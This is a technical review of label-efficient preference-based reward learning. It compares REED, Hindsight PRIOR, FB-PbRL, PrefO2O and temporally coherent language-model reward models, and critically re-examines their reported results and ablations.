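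In the appendix, the two versions of REED have identical means and standard deviations for all six teachers on the walker with 1,000 labels. The same is true of PrefPPO with and without REED on the button task with 10,000 labels. Separate experiments would not produce such closely matching results, so one row in each pair is probably a copy of the other, though this does not affect the main claims.

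### Compared with SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net

Methods that save labels without modelling the environment are a harder comparison for REED than plain PEBBLE. These oracle results include both values of the disputed cell for REED and the value as printed for Meta-Reward-Net.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, contrastive | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
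| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.31 or 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Sweep into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
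| Sweep into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The printed results average 0.64 for contrastive REED over these ten conditions, 0.57 for Meta-Reward-Net and 0.55 for SURF. If the two quadruped entries were swapped by mistake, the correct averages are 0.69 for REED and 0.52 for Meta-Reward-Net.

Metcalf and colleagues write that REED consistently outperforms the other three methods on the locomotion tasks. This is true for the walker and the cheetah, but on the quadruped with 500 labels, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net do as well as REED. REED's 50-label score on the quadruped therefore matches the 500-label scores of only PEBBLE and SURF, not of "existing approaches" in general. On the arm, SURF is slightly ahead in three of the four conditions, but its lead is much smaller than the spread between runs.

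Some of the other methods' scores look suspiciously low. SURF is PEBBLE with additions, yet on the cheetah task with 500 labels it scored 0.56 and PEBBLE scored 0.86. Metcalf and colleagues ran the other methods with their published settings but varied REED's learning rate, batch size and number of training epochs by task, so these experiments can't show how much of REED's lead comes from tuning. They also report that REED was more sensitive to these settings with exact readings than with images. A user who doesn't know the true reward would find the settings hard to tune, because each trial would need fresh labels and there would be no score to compare.

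*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) later ran the same four baselines with five seeds per task, but did not include REED. On the locomotion tasks, PEBBLE averaged 0.48, RUNE 0.49, Meta-Reward-Net 0.53 and SURF 0.55. On the robot-arm tasks, all four were between 0.53 and 0.56. The modest advantage of the other three methods over PEBBLE in the REED paper is therefore not unusual, although the two papers differ in their choice of tasks and label budgets.

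Metcalf and colleagues point out that REED could be combined with any of its rivals, but they did not test a combination.

### Is it the dynamics?

REED makes three changes to PEBBLE. It trains the reward network on unlabelled transitions, encodes the state and the action separately, and predicts next states. Only the prediction concerns the dynamics, so Metcalf and colleagues ran two controls to see whether the other changes could explain the gains.

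One control replaced next-state prediction with another task that needs no labels. The network received a camera image and a slightly altered copy, such as a cropped version, and learned to produce matching features for the two. It was trained on the same stored experience as REED but learned nothing about actions or their results.

| Task, from images | Labels | PEBBLE | Image matching | REED, cosine | REED, contrastive |
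|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Walker | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Cheetah | 250 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

With 50 labels on the walker, the image-matching control made no difference, while REED at least tripled PEBBLE's score. This is good evidence that next-state prediction contributes something that extra training on images does not. The evidence is weaker with more labels. On the quadruped with 500 labels, image matching alone produced about 90% of REED's gain. On the cheetah with 250 labels, the contrastive version of REED only equalled image matching and the cosine version did worse, although Metcalf and colleagues say that REED always did better than image matching.

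The control is limited, too. It was run only with the cosine loss and only on the three moving bodies, and it could not be applied to exact readings, which produced the main results. It also differs from REED in more than the dynamics, since image matching ignores the action. A closer control would have the network predict the next state without knowing the action. If that worked as well as REED, the benefit would come from learning which states tend to follow one another rather than what actions do.

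### The network without the prediction

The other control kept REED's separate encoders for states and actions but left out the training on next-state prediction. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the separate encoders alone made no meaningful difference, so the gains must come from the prediction task. Their results support that conclusion for walking but not for the arm.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | Separate encoders only | REED, contrastive |
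|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 250 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Quadruped | 250 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Button press | 5,000 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Sweep into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Sweep into | 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

On the walker and quadruped, the separate encoders alone do not improve performance, and the whole gain comes from next-state training. Metcalf and colleagues did not run this control with 50 labels, but the gap with 250 labels is so wide that the encoders are unlikely to explain the 50-label results either.

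On the arm, the separate encoders improve on PEBBLE in all six rows, and adding next-state training lowers the score in five of them. There is no sign that the training helps, but the runs vary too much to say that it does harm. With 2,500 labels on the button task, for example, the drop of 0.09 is smaller than its standard error. The pattern is the same when the teachers are imperfect. Averaged over all six teachers, the scores on the button task with 2,500 labels are 0.35 for PEBBLE, 0.53 for the separate encoders and 0.47 for REED.

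With 2,500 labels, the separate encoders also score higher than SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net on both arm tasks. PEBBLE with this slightly different network is therefore the best method in the paper for these tasks when labels are few, although Metcalf and colleagues treat it only as a control.

### Changing the base algorithm

Averaged over the six teachers, dynamics-aware features mostly did not help PrefPPO, though they should help whichever algorithm trains the policy if they make the reward easier to learn.

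| Task | Labels | PrefPPO | With REED, cosine | With REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Walker | 200 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Cheetah | 200 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

On the walker with 200 labels and the oracle teacher, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.78 when Metcalf and colleagues added the cosine version of REED. This drop is probably real, since it is more than four standard errors. On the two arm tasks, PrefPPO never scored above 0.23, with or without REED.

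Metcalf and colleagues suggest that PrefPPO learns slowly, so its stored transitions resemble one another and contain little information about the dynamics. That could explain the lack of a gain, but it doesn't obviously explain a loss or why the quadruped still benefits. The quadruped is the only task on which REED clearly helps with both base algorithms, and the strongest version of the tenfold claim also comes from results on that task.

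### From camera images

With images as input, the tenfold claim holds on all three moving bodies. REED with 50 labels even scores higher than PEBBLE with 1,000. But PEBBLE hardly learns at all from images on two of these tasks. With 1,000 labels, it scores 0.11 on the walker and 0.03 on the cheetah, so beating it with a twentieth of the labels is not much of an achievement. REED itself never gets above 0.23 on the cheetah. The quadruped gives a fairer comparison, with 0.53 to 0.56 for REED with 50 labels and 0.47 for PEBBLE with 1,000. (The text of the paper gives PEBBLE 36% on this task with 500 labels, where the appendix has 23%. REED wins in both cases.)

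PEBBLE was also the only baseline here. In published results with images, SURF came close to the performance of training on the true reward on the walker after 200 labels. This suggests that a stronger baseline was available, though the two experiments differ in their set-up.

REED's results on the robot arm look better with images than with exact state readings. On drawer opening, the contrastive version scored 0.60 with 2,500 labels, while PEBBLE needed 20,000 to reach that score. On door opening, the cosine version scored 0.34 with 2,500 labels, and PEBBLE scored 0.26 with 20,000. On the button and window tasks, REED needed about a quarter of PEBBLE's labels. PEBBLE already scored about 0.9 on drawer closing, which was easy, and no method scored above 0.12 on sweeping, which was very hard. However, neither control was run on the arm with images, so these gains too may come from the separate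 encoders.

### Wrong answers from the teacher

Contrastive REED has the highest average across the oracle, equal, mistake and noisy teachers, at 0.68, compared with 0.54 for SURF and 0.53 for PEBBLE. These averages show that REED is still ahead when labels are imperfect, but they don't show that its advantage grows, as Metcalf and colleagues suggest when they state that its benefits are especially pronounced when some labels are wrong.

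On the three locomotion tasks, contrastive REED's advantage over PEBBLE does not grow when the teacher makes errors. Across these tasks and budgets of 50 to 1,000 labels, contrastive REED raises PEBBLE's score by an average of 0.27 with the oracle teacher, 0.25 with the noisy teacher and 0.13 with the mistake teacher, which is wrong one time in ten. On the quadruped with 500 labels, it raises the score from 0.56 to 1.1 with the oracle teacher, but only from 0.48 to 0.64 with the mistake teacher. On the cheetah with 500 labels and the mistake teacher, it lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.72.

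The two kinds of error may affect REED differently because the noisy teacher errs mainly on pairs that are nearly equal, while the mistake teacher also gets obvious pairs wrong. Dynamics-aware features extend each label to other actions with similar outcomes, which helps when the label is right but would also spread a wrong label about an obvious pair.

On the button task, most of REED's added resistance to wrong labels comes from the network's separate encoders rather than from next-state prediction. With the mistake teacher and 2,500 labels, PEBBLE scores 0.21 and REED scores 0.42, a larger gain than with the oracle. But the separate encoders without next-state prediction score 0.38, and with 10,000 labels they score 0.66 to REED's 0.61.

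### Steadier rewards and second-hand rewards

One hypothesis behind REED is that training on every transition keeps the reward estimates stable while the policy learns from them. To test this on the walker and the quadruped, Metcalf and colleagues measured how much the predicted reward of each stored transition varied across updates of the reward model. With few labels, the predicted rewards varied less under the cosine version of REED than under PEBBLE, but with 500 or more labels there was little difference.

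This fits the scores, where REED's lead also tends to shrink as labels accumulate. But a stable reward isn't necessarily a good one, since a model that gave every transition the same reward would be stable but useless for teaching a policy which behavior is preferred.

To test the quality of the reward more directly, Metcalf and colleagues also froze the reward model at the end of training and trained a new agent on it from scratch. If a reward is good only for the states that its original agent visited, a new agent that visits different states will learn the wrong behavior.

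On the quadruped, new agents trained on REED's frozen rewards did at least as well as the original agents, which had learned alongside the reward, and did better when the reward had been trained on more than 200 labels. They also learned faster than an agent given the true reward. With PEBBLE's frozen rewards, new agents did better than, as well as or worse than the original ones, depending on the number of labels. On the walker, new agents usually did slightly worse than the original ones under both methods. Metcalf and colleagues take this as a sign that the rewards had overfitted to the transitions used in training. REED's frozen rewards still gave better policies than PEBBLE's.

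A reward that works for new agents improves label efficiency because its preference labels have to be collected only once. However, these tests changed only the agent and kept the body, task and dynamics the same, so they don't show whether REED's rewards would still work if the environment changed, such as with a heavier robot or a slippery floor.

### Collapse and overfitting

The cosine version's features collapsed so often on the arm tasks with exact readings that the main table lists "Collapses" instead of a score for all four. The table's average of 0.47 for this version must count those four entries as zero. Over the six walking and running conditions, it averages 0.80, compared with 0.52 for PEBBLE. The contrastive version did not collapse and did about as well on walking and running, so there is little reason to prefer the cosine loss unless the states are known to be varied.

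Metcalf and colleagues attribute the collapse to the similarity of the arm's states. With camera images, the average cosine similarity is 0.7 instead of 0.9, and the cosine version did not collapse. It beat the contrastive version on the button task, averaging 0.41 against 0.35. But the network for images also has a layer that rescales each feature to a standard spread across the batch, which magnifies small differences between states, and on the arm it predicts five steps ahead instead of one. Either difference could have helped prevent collapse.

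Too much next-state training can harm the reward model even without a collapse. When a policy learns slowly or the states hardly vary, the replay buffer fills with near-copies of the same transitions, and the network overfits to them. On the image-based sweeping task, this made the reward model worse at predicting preferences, so Metcalf and colleagues ran the next-state training only at every fifth reward update. The two tasks share features, and beyond some point, improving next-state prediction makes preference prediction worse, or the reverse.

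This kind of overfitting is hard to detect in practice because the next-state loss doesn't reveal it. A user would have to set aside some labelled pairs to check the reward model's predictions, and with only 50 labels there are few to spare.

### Evidence from later work

In a survey published the same year, Kaufmann and colleagues write that REED significantly improves sample efficiency, and they don't mention the weaker results on the arm. *UBP2* uses its learned dynamics model for planning, so its good results on Meta-World don't show whether a dynamics-aware reward would help on those tasks.

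Verma and Metcalf's experiments are more relevant, although they are not an independent check, because Katherine Metcalf is also the first author of the REED papers. They built a dynamics-aware reward with a bisimulation objective instead, which gives two states similar features if they earn similar rewards and lead to similar states. This reward produced better policies than PEBBLE, so the benefit of encoding the dynamics is not limited to REED's network and losses. But it did worse than their main method, Hindsight PRIOR, which uses a world model to estimate which steps of a segment mattered most and assigns reward accordingly. Verma and Metcalf conclude that dynamics awareness explains only part of Hindsight PRIOR's gain, and that the rest comes from better credit assignment.

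## Longer-range prediction for credit assignment and pretraining

REED predicts one step ahead, so it learns an action's immediate effect but not whether the action matters fifty steps later. Hindsight PRIOR uses longer predictions to assign credit for a preference to individual steps of a segment. FB-PbRL uses them to learn features for many possible rewards before anyone labels a preference. PrefO2O and temporally coherent reward modelling also learn from whole segments or whole answers, but neither predicts future states.

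### Hindsight PRIOR: credit from a world model's attention

The Bradley-Terry loss gives every step of a segment the same credit. Verma and Metcalf divide the credit according to how much each step helps a world model predict what follows. Their world model is a transformer, a network that uses attention weights to set how much each earlier item in a sequence contributes to a prediction. The method adds the following steps to PEBBLE.

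1. The program trains the world model on the replay buffer to predict the next state from the preceding states and actions.
2. It runs each labelled segment through the world model and records the attention on each step when the model predicts the final state. The average over the network's layers is the step's importance, α*ₜ*.
3. It adds up the reward model's predictions for the segment to get a total, *Ĝ*.
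4. It gives each step a target reward of α*ₜĜ* and trains the reward model on both the labels and these targets.

The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\hat r(s_t, a_t) - \alpha_t\, \hat G\big)^2$$

where *L*_BT is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, *T* is the length of the segment and λ sets the weight of the new term. The world model needs no labels or extra environment steps.

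The attention weights sum to 1, so the targets add up to the total that the reward model already predicts. The new term therefore changes how the reward is divided within a segment, while the labels still determine which segment gets more. For the arm that waves for 49 steps and then presses a button, the reward model might spread a total of 1 evenly, at 0.02 per step. If the world model gives the press a weight of 0.51 and each waving step 0.01, those weights become the target rewards, and the press is worth 51 times as much as each waving step.

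Attention weights are never negative, so all the targets in a segment have the same sign. If a robot walks well for 40 steps and then falls, and the predicted total is negative, the new term also pushes the rewards for the good steps below zero. Only the labels on other segments can correct this.

The table gives normalised success rates for the six arm tasks and normalised returns for the other three, all with the oracle teacher. The last column is the best score among SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net.

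| Task | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window open | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Door open | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Drawer open | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Sweep into | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Button press | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Door unlock | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Walker | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Cheetah | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Quadruped | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

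Verma and Metcalf report that Hindsight PRIOR outperforms the average of the four other methods by 20% on Meta-World and 15% on the DeepMind Control Suite. Its gains over the best other method in each collection are 18% and 7%. The Meta-World arm results are the stronger evidence, since Hindsight PRIOR scores highest on all six tasks. On the walker it scores below SURF, although the paper states that it matches or exceeds the baselines on every task. By contrast, when REED was given exact readings, its next-state prediction helped with walking but not with the arm.

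On some robot arm tasks, Hindsight PRIOR reached an 80% success rate with half as many labels as the other methods. On window opening, it did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong, but Verma and Metcalf tested the effect of wrong labels only on this task and only against PEBBLE.

### Does the attention matter?

Several variants help explain the gain. Giving every step an equal share of the total did only marginally better than PEBBLE when Verma and Metcalf tried it, so smoothing the rewards within a segment is not enough to produce the gain. A reward model trained almost entirely on the new term learned nothing useful. Attention can show which steps mattered but not whether they were good or bad, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies the new term perfectly. Adding SURF's guessed labels and cropping brought no real improvement, and segments of 200 steps worked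 about as well as segments of 50.

Another variant rescaled the attention weights to lie between 0 and 1 and then applied a softmax. This limits the largest weight to 2.7 times the smallest, so it would flatten a sharply peaked pattern, although Verma and Metcalf describe it as amplifying the differences. In the button example, the weight of the press would fall from 0.51 to 0.05. The variant performed about as well as the original, so if the original weights were that uneven, the method needs only a rough ranking of the steps. If they were nearly uniform, the original method works with very small differences in credit.

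The method assumes that the steps a world model needs for prediction are also the steps that people care about. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the world model attended to the point where the character leaps from a platform, which a person would probably also notice. The assumption fails when something matters to the labeller but has little effect on what happens next. A robot arm that scratches a table on its way to the button reaches the same final position as one that doesn't, so attending to the scratch would do little to improve the world model's predictions. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people may consider different states important. Scripted teachers cannot test the assumption, because they add up the true reward and don't focus on some steps more than others.

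Better credit assignment was not the only reason an earlier version of the method needed fewer labels. Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, tested it on an 8 × 8 grid where the agent had to reach the opposite corner. It needed 40 labels, compared with 96 for PEBBLE. With 40 labels, PEBBLE had learned positive rewards everywhere, which can make it worthwhile for the agent to avoid the goal and keep collecting reward. When they forced all rewards to be negative, PEBBLE also found the best route with 40 labels, although its reward still resembled the true one less closely than their method's did. Much of the reduction in labels therefore came from the absolute level of the reward, which comparisons do not determine.

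*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) changes the reward model's input instead of its targets. The reward for a step depends on its state, its action, and the next *k* steps of the segment, which the method compresses into a short vector. If the same grasp sometimes holds and sometimes slips, this model can reward the two outcomes differently, while REED's cannot.

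### Successor measures

Hindsight PRIOR still needs labels to learn a reward and then has to train a policy on it. FB-PbRL, which *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* introduces, does most of the learning before it uses any labels. It works offline, from a fixed set of stored trajectories, and relies on the successor measure. For a policy π, this is the expected discounted number of visits to each state:

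$$M^{\pi}(s, a, s^{+}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbb{1}\{s_t = s^{+}\} \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

In the corridor with six cells, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a robot in cell 4 moves right until it reaches cell 6, then stays there. Its successor measure is 1 for cell 4, 0.9 for cell 5 and 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 for cell 6. Multiplying each value by the reward of its cell and summing the products gives the robot's expected return. If only cell 6 gives a reward of 1, the return is 8.1, and if only cell 5 does, it is 0.9. The program therefore has to learn a policy's successor measure only once to evaluate that policy under any reward.

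A table of visits between all pairs of states would be far too large for a walking robot. The forward-backward method approximates it with two neural networks that each output a short vector. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) gives the factorisation as

$$F(s, a, z)^{\top} B(s^{+}) \approx \frac{M^{\pi_z}(s, a, s^{+})}{\rho(s^{+})}$$

where ρ is the distribution of states in the data and *z* is a vector that selects one policy from a large family. The forward network *F* describes where the policy goes from a state and action. The backward network *B* describes a destination, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets its output as a summary of the possible routes there.

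Multiplying both sides by ρ and the reward, and summing over states, gives the expected return:

$$Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)^{\top} z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\big[B(s)\, r(s)\big]$$

The reward function enters this formula only through the vector *z*ᵣ. During pretraining, the algorithm samples many values of *z* and trains each policy π_*z* to choose the action with the highest *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)ᵀ*z*. For a new reward, it computes *z*ᵣ and uses the corresponding policy without further reinforcement learning.

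Pretraining needs no rewards or labels because it relies on a consistency rule: the visits expected from the current state equal the present visit plus γ times those expected from the next state. FB-PbRL mostly uses γ = 0.98, so it predicts roughly 50 steps ahead.

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the factorisation can in theory represent any reward. With the 50 or 100 features that FB-PbRL uses, the guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of those features, for which *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) states that the selected policy is optimal.

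### From preferences to one task vector

The formula for *z*ᵣ needs rewards, while a labeller gives only comparisons. FB-PbRL closes this gap by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of the backward features, *r*(*s*) = *B*(*s*)ᵀψ. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$z_r = H\psi, \qquad H = \mathbb{E}\big[B(s)\,B(s)^{\top}\big]$$

Pretraining includes a loss that pushes *H* towards the identity matrix, so *z*ᵣ and ψ are nearly the same vector. Let *b*_σ be the average of *B* over the *k* steps of a segment. The segment's summed reward is then approximately *k* times *z*ᵀ*b*_σ. After dividing by *k*, which only changes the scale, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

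$$P(\sigma^{+} \succ \sigma^{-}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-z^{\top}(b_{\sigma^+} - b_{\sigma^-})\big)}$$

This is logistic regression on the difference between the two segments' average features, and the only unknowns are the 50 or 100 numbers in *z*. If the preferred segment's features average (0.6, 0.2) and the other's average (0.1, 0.4), then *z* = (1, 0) gives the observed preference a probability of 0.62, and *z* = (2, −1) gives it 0.77. The loss is convex in *z*, so a search over *z* cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, as training a reward network can. However, FB-PbRL's published algorithm rescales *z* to a fixed length after every update, and the convexity guarantee does not strictly cover this restricted search.

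Zhan and colleagues' REGIME also assumes a reward that is linear in known features. FB-PbRL learns the features from unlabelled data, and its guarantee has a similar form. The possible shortfall shrinks roughly with √(*d*/*n*) for *d* features and *n* labels, as long as the labelled pairs differ in every feature direction. The guarantee also includes a term for pretraining errors, which more labels do not remove.

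To test the linear assumption, the researchers fitted the true rewards of 16 tasks as weighted sums of the pretrained features. The mean squared error ranged from 0.0004 to 0.058, which they call extremely low. But rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.058 means predictions are typically off by about 0.24. The smallest errors come from maze tasks where the reward is almost always zero, so a model that always predicted zero would also do well there. The backward features used in the experiments also depend only on the state, so a labeller's preference for less effort can affect the reward only if the effort shows up in the state.

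### Why the search is not enough

The pretrained networks must cover every possible task, so they may represent any particular one poorly. The search can also return a vector unlike those used in pretraining, and the policy for that vector may be bad. FB-PbRL therefore keeps training the networks after the labels arrive. It adjusts *B* and *z* together to fit the preferences, and continues training *F* and *B* to predict visits under the policy for the current *z*. Because the features now change along with *z*, the problem is no longer convex.

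In the main test, a scripted teacher gave 2,000 labels on pairs of 200-step segments. The table shows average returns over four tasks in each domain, out of a maximum of about 1,000. Its search-only average for the cheetah is recalculated from the individual tasks, because the printed average of 345 does not match them.

| Domain | Best of five earlier offline methods | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned |
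|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass in a maze | 338 | 69 | 571 |

The search alone beats the earlier methods in the three locomotion domains but fails in the maze. Fine-tuning improves the average in every domain. Better use of labels may not be the only reason for the large margins. The stored trajectories come from an exploration algorithm that was not optimizing for any task, and the earlier methods may have had trouble learning a policy from such data even with a good reward.

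A second test helps separate these explanations. The original forward-backward method received 10,000 true rewards, while FB-PbRL received 2,000 comparisons drawn from the same number of transitions. FB-PbRL scored higher on the cheetah (645 to 386), the quadruped (826 to 562) and the maze (501 to 399), and slightly lower on the walker (699 to 720). Comparisons contain less information than rewards, so FB-PbRL's advantage probably comes from fine-tuning on a single task, which the reward-based method did not do.

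In this second setting, reducing the labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered the quadruped's score by only about 10%. On the walker, FB-PbRL with fewer than 500 labels scored slightly lower than PSM, another method that used true rewards. These budgets are not directly comparable with REED's 50 labels, because REED collects its own experience and selects its preference queries during training.

### Noise, human labels and the Bradley-Terry reward

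FB-PbRL's performance on the quadruped declined gradually as more labels were corrupted, and with 20% corrupted it still beat the earlier offline methods. Some of the corrupted answers became ties instead of the opposite answer, so this noise is milder than flipping every corrupted label. The form of the loss may also help, because the published version uses cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1. At a temperature of 1, no predicted probability can exceed 0.88, and the loss on a wrong label cannot exceed 2.13.

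The tests with human labels are less informative about label efficiency. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, FB-PbRL scored 70 with one dataset and 89 with another, compared with 76 and 75 for DPPO, an earlier offline method. Each run used 100 human labels, but 60% of the labels in the first dataset and 55% in the second contradicted the task's true reward, more than the 50% expected from guessing. Much of the policies' skill probably came from the stored demonstrations, which they were also trained to imitate on this task. On a button-pressing task with 200 human labels, FB-PbRL succeeded 71% of the time and the best earlier method 70%.

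The paper also argues that ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models fit the true reward poorly. On two walker tasks, the predictions of a reward network trained on preferences clustered in the middle of the range, whatever the true reward was. Computing the task vector from these predictions gave much lower returns than computing it from the true rewards. Fine-tuning with such a reward network also did worse than FB-PbRL, scoring 537 on the cheetah, 601 on the walker and 714 on the quadruped.

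Clustering alone would be weak evidence, because comparisons do not determine the scale of the reward. The lower returns are more convincing, but they are not evidence against the Bradley-Terry model itself, because FB-PbRL's search minimises the same loss and *B*(*s*)ᵀ*z* is effectively a reward function. These results favour a small linear reward on pretrained features over a separate network that learns everything from the labels.

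### What FB-PbRL needs from the data

The savings in labels depend on a large and varied dataset. Each domain's dataset had 5 million transitions. In the maze, most of the data came from the top-left room, where the agent starts, and very little came from the bottom-right room. Even with 2,000 labels and fine-tuning, the agent scored 6 out of 1,000 when the goal was in the bottom-right room. Labels cannot make up for the missing data, because the networks have not learned how to reach that room.

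The method also requires more compute. Four walker tasks took 68.5 hours on one type of GPU, including 18.5 hours of shared pretraining, compared with 44 hours for OPRL, an earlier method that chooses its questions by disagreement sampling. A preliminary online version, which collects its own trajectories, averaged 665 on the quadruped, while PrefPPO averaged 284. PrefPPO is a weak baseline, so it is unclear how the online version would compare with PEBBLE or REED.

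### PrefO2O: carrying preferences to a new task

FB-PbRL reuses what it learned about the environment but needs new labels for every task. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reuse labels from other tasks and collect none for the new one. They assume that people judge related tasks in similar ways, for example by preferring a robot arm that goes straight to an object over one that wanders.

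The offline stage uses 100 human labels for each of up to three source tasks. A network turns each segment into a short vector. Each task has its own input layer, so robots with different joints can share the rest of the network. The method subtracts one segment's vector from the other's and compresses the difference into a "preference vector". Training keeps enough information in this vector to predict the label and makes its distribution similar across tasks. A reward model learns from the same segment vectors.

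On the new task, PrefO2O runs PEBBLE with machine-made labels in place of human ones. It matches unlabelled pairs from the new task to labelled source pairs by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one set of points to another. The version it uses compares distances within each set, so two pairs match if they occupy similar positions among their neighbours. If *T*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the match between source pair *i* and new pair *j*, the support for an answer *y* is

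$$p_j(y) = \frac{\sum_i T_{ij}\, \mathbb{1}\{y_i = y\}}{\sum_i T_{ij}}$$

The program labels the new pair with the answer that has the most support, then weights the label by that support and by how closely the new pair resembles the source pairs. If 60% of the matches favour the first segment, and the new pair is as unusual as an average source pair, the label's weight is 0.6 × *e*⁻¹, or about 0.22.

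Distances within each set do not always determine the labels. If the source pairs where the first segment won form a cluster of the same shape as those where the second won, swapping the two clusters leaves all the distances unchanged but reverses every label. The machine-made labels were accurate enough in the tests to suggest that this didn't happen. They matched the true reward more often than labels from a vision-language model or from PEARL, an earlier method that matches raw states and actions.

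On Meta-World, the Robosuite arm tasks and a walker, Wang and colleagues report that PrefO2O matched or exceeded agents trained on labels from the true reward. PrefO2O started with a pretrained reward model, while those agents started from scratch, so the comparison favours it early in training. Moving to a different robot lowered its results by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a physical arm, it stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for PEARL. The combined difference, 13 successes to 3, is unlikely to be due to chance.

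Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot method did poorly in these tests even with 100 extra labels on the new task. But it had only 100 labels for each source task, far fewer than the thousands it was designed for, so the result shows mainly that PrefO2O works with less source data.

PrefO2O improves sample efficiency by assuming that tasks share preferences, rather than by linking rewards to dynamics, and it does not predict next states. Removing the learned preference space hurt performance most consistently. Without the pretrained reward model, the agent learned more slowly at first but later caught up on several tasks. The method cannot learn a preference that none of the source tasks involves, such as carrying a full cup without spilling it.

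### Temporally coherent reward models for language

Language models raise a similar credit assignment problem. A standard reward model reads an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and produces a score after each, but training uses only the last score, so the earlier ones are close to noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains the earlier scores to predict the final one, using the same comparisons of whole answers.

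Let *r*ₖ be the model's output after token *k*, and *r*_K its output after the last token. The method adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{look}} = \sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - \mathrm{sg}(r_K)\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - \mathrm{sg}(r_{k+1})\big)^2$$

The first pulls every intermediate score towards the final one, and the second pulls it towards the next one. As in REED, sg is the stop-gradient. An ideal intermediate score is the expected final score given the text so far, because that minimizes the squared error. For example, if answers that begin in a certain way end with a score of 2 half the time and −1 otherwise, the ideal score for that beginning is their average, 0.5.

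The table shows how often the models identified the preferred answer from the full text and from only the first half.

| Model | Full answer, standard | Full answer, coherent | First half, standard | First half, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |

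Accuracy rises sharply on half answers but hardly changes on full answers. The extra terms therefore make better use of the model's intermediate outputs but do not help it learn the preferences. Nikulkov used a dataset of 80,000 comparisons and did not test smaller label budgets, so we can infer little from the results about label efficiency in the sense used for robots.

The scores can locate mistakes. When an answer listed the Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the wrong number. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a mathematical solution, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematical answers scored 44.9, slightly above the 43.2 of the strongest earlier method trained only on final outcomes. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on labels for individual steps scored 73.5, so outcome labels alone still leave much of the credit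 assignment unsolved.

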